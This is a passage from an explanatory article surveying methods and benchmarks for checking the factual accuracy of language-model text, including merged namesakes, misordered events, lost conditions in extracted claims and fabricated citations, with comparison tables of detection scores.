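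| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would see | People the facts came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu-2-13b-DPO | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The two scores rank the open models differently. Llama copied the passages more faithfully than Tulu, which helped its FActScore, but it also mixed people up more often. ChatGPT's answers usually mentioned that there was more than one person.

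The paper's abstract reports a drop of over 10% for four open models, but the detailed results don't support this. When all 500 names were scored automatically, the drop for these models ranged from 2.3 to 11.1 percentage points, depending on the model and the examples in the prompt, and only Llama-2-13b-chat exceeded 10. The automatic score probably understates the problem, though. On the 100 Llama biographies that people also read, it showed a drop of 8.9 points, while the human annotators found 16.4.

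Lee, Ye and Choi also found that models merge details of people with the same name when they answer short questions. A request for a "biography of the person" may encourage merging, because it implies that only one person has that name. The models date from 2023, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current chatbots. But the flaw in FActScore doesn't depend on the model, since any text that merges two people without saying so can score 100%.

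### True events in the wrong order

Grouping facts by person doesn't help when the text gets the person right but the order of events wrong. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives the example of a story in which Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. If a version puts the outing first, each event in it still happened, but it shifts the blame by suggesting that the outing provoked the violence.

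Their benchmark, MontageLie, has 1,303 such cases, built from summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini split each true summary into events, and a program shuffled them by a chosen amount. The model then wrote a new summary one event at a time, under instructions to treat each event as happening after the last. The amount of shuffling is

*D* = (pairs of events in the wrong order) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2),

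where *n* is the number of events. Five events form ten pairs, so if six pairs are in the wrong order, *D* is 0.6. *D* is between 0.80 and 0.90 at the easy level, 0.55 and 0.65 at medium, 0.30 and 0.40 at hard, and 0.05 and 0.15 at extreme. The extreme level is the hardest because the false version stays closest to the true one.

A story can also remain true when it is told out of order, so the benchmark includes retellings that change the order of narration, for instance with flashbacks, but keep the real order of events clear. A good checker should accept these. The scores for the original and retold versions were similar, so the checkers did not seem to penalise stories just for being told out of order.

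FActScore averaged an AUROC of 50.45%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. It could hardly have done better, since the true and false versions contain the same events. Among models that read both texts in full and gave one overall score, GPT-4o-mini did best, at 64.23%. It had also written the false versions, which may have made them easier or harder for it to recognise.

Zheng and colleagues then built a checker called DoveScore, which does look at order. It works in three steps:

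1. A model divides the text into events, such as a resignation, and descriptive facts that don't depend on order, such as octopuses having three hearts.
2. It checks each one against the source.
3. It sorts the correct events twice, once by when they happen in the source and once by when they happen in the text, and compares the two lists.

The result is

DoveScore = *α* · *S*ᴇ · (1 − *D*) + (1 − *α*) · *S*ᴅ,

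where *S*ᴇ is the share of events that are correct, *S*ᴅ is the share of descriptive facts that are correct, and *α* is the share of all the facts that are events. *D* now measures the disagreement between the two sorted lists.

In a text with five events and five descriptive facts, all true, *α* is 0.5. If six of the ten pairs of events are in the wrong order, DoveScore is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.70, while FActScore is still 1. If only one pair is in the wrong order, DoveScore is 0.95, even though that error may swap a cause and its effect.

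The table gives AUROC as a percentage. AlignScore, which checks one sentence at a time, was the best of the earlier methods that split the text.

| Checker | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 50.85 | 51.06 | 50.24 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
| AlignScore | 56.51 | 56.89 | 56.82 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
| GPT-4o-mini, whole text | 68.77 | 66.39 | 63.17 | 58.57 | 64.23 |
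| DoveScore | 69.06 | 68.27 | 65.80 | 57.87 | 65.25 |

DoveScore's headline gain of over 8 points is its lead over AlignScore. DoveScore uses GPT-4o-mini, and it beat the same model judging the whole text by only 1 point on average and did slightly worse at the extreme level. DoveScore's main advantage over a whole-text judge may be that it shows which events are out of order.

These judges were released in 2024 and 2025, and none was among the strongest models of its time. No rerun of MontageLie with current models seems to have been published. Current models can follow much longer chains of events and might do far better. The weakness is not confined to systems that split text into facts. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a related test of models as readers, 12 of 14 accepted unsupported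 conclusions from truthful fragments more than 65% of the time. Checking for direct support made four models' decisions 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points more accurate.

### How much context should a claim keep?

Splitting a claim into parts can expose a false relation as well as hide one. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a scientific claim that a gene variant raises the production of one protein, alters another, and thereby causes certain neurons to degenerate. The first two parts are true, but the third is false because the variant delays the degeneration. A checker accepted the claim as a whole, apparently because most of it was right. After a system split the claim into three parts, the checker rejected the third.

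That worked because "causes" stayed inside one of the pieces. Splitting becomes a problem when a piece loses words it needs. "He was a director" can't be checked until someone adds a name, but adding too much changes the claim being checked. If the piece becomes "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director", the checker has to verify the decade as well as the profession, and may reject a true statement about his job.

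*DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) gives the checker the source, the short claim and an expanded version of the claim that adds context. The checker verifies only the short claim and uses the expanded one to interpret it. In one of the paper's examples, "She wrote for the school's newspaper" passed on its own. The checker rejected it when given the expanded version, which names the journalist Nikole Hannah-Jones and Wesleyan University's newspaper. The original sentence had attached a plausible student job to the wrong university, and splitting it into short claims had removed the university's name.

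In another example, the added context wrongly gave the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera another wrestler's real name. A checker that read only the expanded claim rejected the true statement that he had begun a wrestling career, while DnDScore accepted it.

Scores depended heavily on the checking method. On the same biographies from 12 models, checking each piece without added context gave an average score of 33.0%. Adding context to each piece before checking it gave 46.0%. Adding context to the sentence, splitting it, and checking each piece alongside the full sentence gave 61.5%. This 28.5-point difference suggests that scores from different checkers aren't comparable.

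Wanner and colleagues support their method mainly with examples and don't show that its verdicts agree better with human verdicts overall. They tested it only on biographies of one known person. The method might help with merged namesakes if the added context identified Dick Hanley as the swimmer. If the context gives only his name, the checker can still find his death date on the other Dick Hanley's page.

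A claim can also lose a condition when a system extracts it from an answer. *VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an answer about what would happen to the price of gold if people stopped buying it as jewellery. SAFE, an earlier system that checks facts with Google Search, extracted the claim that the price could drop by 20–50% or more but left out the condition. It also dropped the word that marked one part of the answer as the cause of another.

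Human annotators examined 451 facts that SAFE had extracted from chatbots' answers. About 13% were incomplete, and half of those lacked a condition. SAFE also lost an average of 1.24 relations of time, cause or condition per answer. If extraction drops a false relation, later steps can't detect it.

VeriFact tries to put this information back before checking anything. Three language models look for incomplete facts and lost relations. If any of them finds a problem, the system rewrites the incomplete fact or adds a new fact for the lost relation. On answers chosen because they often caused problems, the share of incomplete facts fell from 56.7% with SAFE to 22.5% with VeriFact, and lost relations fell from 1.22 to 0.76 per answer. Another system, VERIFY, lost only 0.51 relations per answer, but only because it extracted fewer and longer facts, which makes errors harder to locate.

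When annotators completed the incomplete facts by hand, 24.9% received a different verdict. Many went from supported to contradicted, so a checker that ignores missing conditions will tend to overrate a model's accuracy. In the DnDScore study, by contrast, adding context changed 16.5% of verdicts from false to true and only 0.5% from true to false. This is probably because the claims in that study often lacked a name when separated from their context, which made true claims hard to confirm. SAFE had already filled in most names, so the missing details were more often conditions the claim needed to be true.

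Liu and colleagues measured how many relations VeriFact recovers, but not how often it judges them correctly. A system could extract "the outing led to the violence" as a separate fact and still accept it after finding a page that mentions both the outing and the violence.

### References made of real parts

Citations seem easier to check because the relations between their parts are explicit. The title, authors, venue and identifier should all belong to the same work, and catalogues record which ones do, so a checker can find the right record and compare each field with it.

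*CiteAudit* describes a system that does this with several language models working together. One extracts the fields from a paper, others search the web and scholarly sites, and a judge compares the reference with what they find. In the formal definition, a reference passes only if every field matches:

*S* = *m*(title) × *m*(authors) × *m*(identifier) × *m*(venue) × *m*(year),

where each *m* is 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. One wrong field makes the product 0, however real its contents are. This is a test of relations, because the name of a real researcher fails if that researcher didn't write the paper.

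The instructions to the judge are looser than the formula. The title must match word for word, but the judge accepts shortened author lists and rejects a list only if few surnames overlap or other people have clearly replaced a substantial part of it. The final rule depends only on the title and authors. The false "MuSR" reference from the NeurIPS audit, which has a partly wrong author list and the wrong conference, might therefore pass. The printed instructions also give the judge no identifier to compare, so a reference with the correct title and authors but another paper's identifier, like the mismatches İlter found, could pass too.

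Some of this tolerance is necessary. Papers often appear first as preprints and later in a journal, with a different year and venue, and many citation styles shorten author lists. Stricter rules would flag many genuine references.

The benchmark has two parts. For the first, the researchers created 2,500 false references by changing titles, authors or other details of real ones, and kept 3,586 real references unchanged. For the second, they collected 467 false and 2,889 correct references from real papers and checked them by hand. The table shows the share of false references that each system caught and the share of correct ones that it flagged as false.

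| System | Caught, created set | Wrongly flagged, created set | Caught, real papers | Wrongly flagged, real papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 97% | 4% | 95% | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 0% | 78% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% | 75% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 94% | 75% | 26% |
| GPTZero | 72% | 17% | 72% | 47% |

GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the correct references in the created set but almost half of those from real papers, so results on created test data can be misleading. Part of the problem was that general chatbots did not reliably search even when told to. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may search more reliably.

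Even a 5% false-alarm rate is high when errors are rare. If 0.39% of references are false, as Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv, 10,000 references would include 39 false ones. CiteAudit would catch about 37 of them but also flag about 514 correct references, so someone would still have to check every flagged reference by hand.

Nor does CiteAudit check whether the cited paper supports the sentence that cites it, which would require reading the paper.

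### What it would take to check relations

Chiang and Lee point out a kind of error that their own method misses. Their example is a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true and would pass FActScore, and only the word "because" is wrong. Their method doesn't catch the error because there are no namesakes to separate, and DoveScore wouldn't help either because neither fact is an event. Chiang and Lee wrote in 2024 that they knew of no work that evaluated this kind of error.

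To catch a false connection between true statements, a checker first has to treat the connection as a separate claim. Some newer systems do something like this. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has a model list the causal, temporal and other relations in a sentence before splitting it. *FECT* (2025), which checks statements about call-centre conversations, instructs the model to verify the words and the relation between them in separate steps.

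*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) goes further and leaves most sentences whole. The system builds a network from the pairs of entities that a sentence explicitly links. If the network is in one piece and no two entities are more than three links apart, the system checks the sentence as a whole. Otherwise it checks each link, using the full sentence as context, and searches again for evidence on any link it can't settle. On 5,020 sentences from chatbots' answers and two specialised test sets, this method had the best average results across five underlying models. But it checks one sentence at a time, so it could miss a false order of events spread over a paragraph.

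Checking every possible relation in a long text would take a lot of work. A ChatGPT biography in the FActScore study had about 35 facts, which form 35 × 34 / 2 = 595 pairs. Most of those pairs have no connection, so ElementCheck considers only links that the sentence states. It therefore misses links that a reader infers, as in the story of Amy and Mike, where no sentence states that the outing caused the violence. D-FActScore handles inferences about who a fact describes, and DoveScore handles inferences about when an event happened. Inferences about causes, motives and responsibility would need their own rules.

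Fact-checking systems may also find no evidence against a false link. *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) uses rules about relations between events, under which evidence that one event prevented another counts against a claim that the first caused the second. This works when a source covers the relation. But probably no reference work records that the Eiffel Tower did not start the global green architecture movement, just as no page records that Julia Faye did not appear in *Cleopatra*. A checker that treats missing evidence as refutation will reject many true but obscure links, while one that treats it as uncertainty will leave most false links unresolved. Film credits are complete enough that a missing name is evidence against an appearance, but nobody keeps a complete list of causal relations.

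Researchers have tested checkers on merged people, shuffled events and lost relations, but each test covers only one kind of error. A fairer comparison would start from one true passage, make one false version with an invented name and another using only real parts, and measure which one checkers catch more often. CiteAudit comes close to having the data for this, because each of its 2,500 false references was made by changing a known field. But it reports only combined totals, and many of the changes put a made-up title or author into a real reference, so even a breakdown by field wouldn't fully separate invented parts from misplaced ones.
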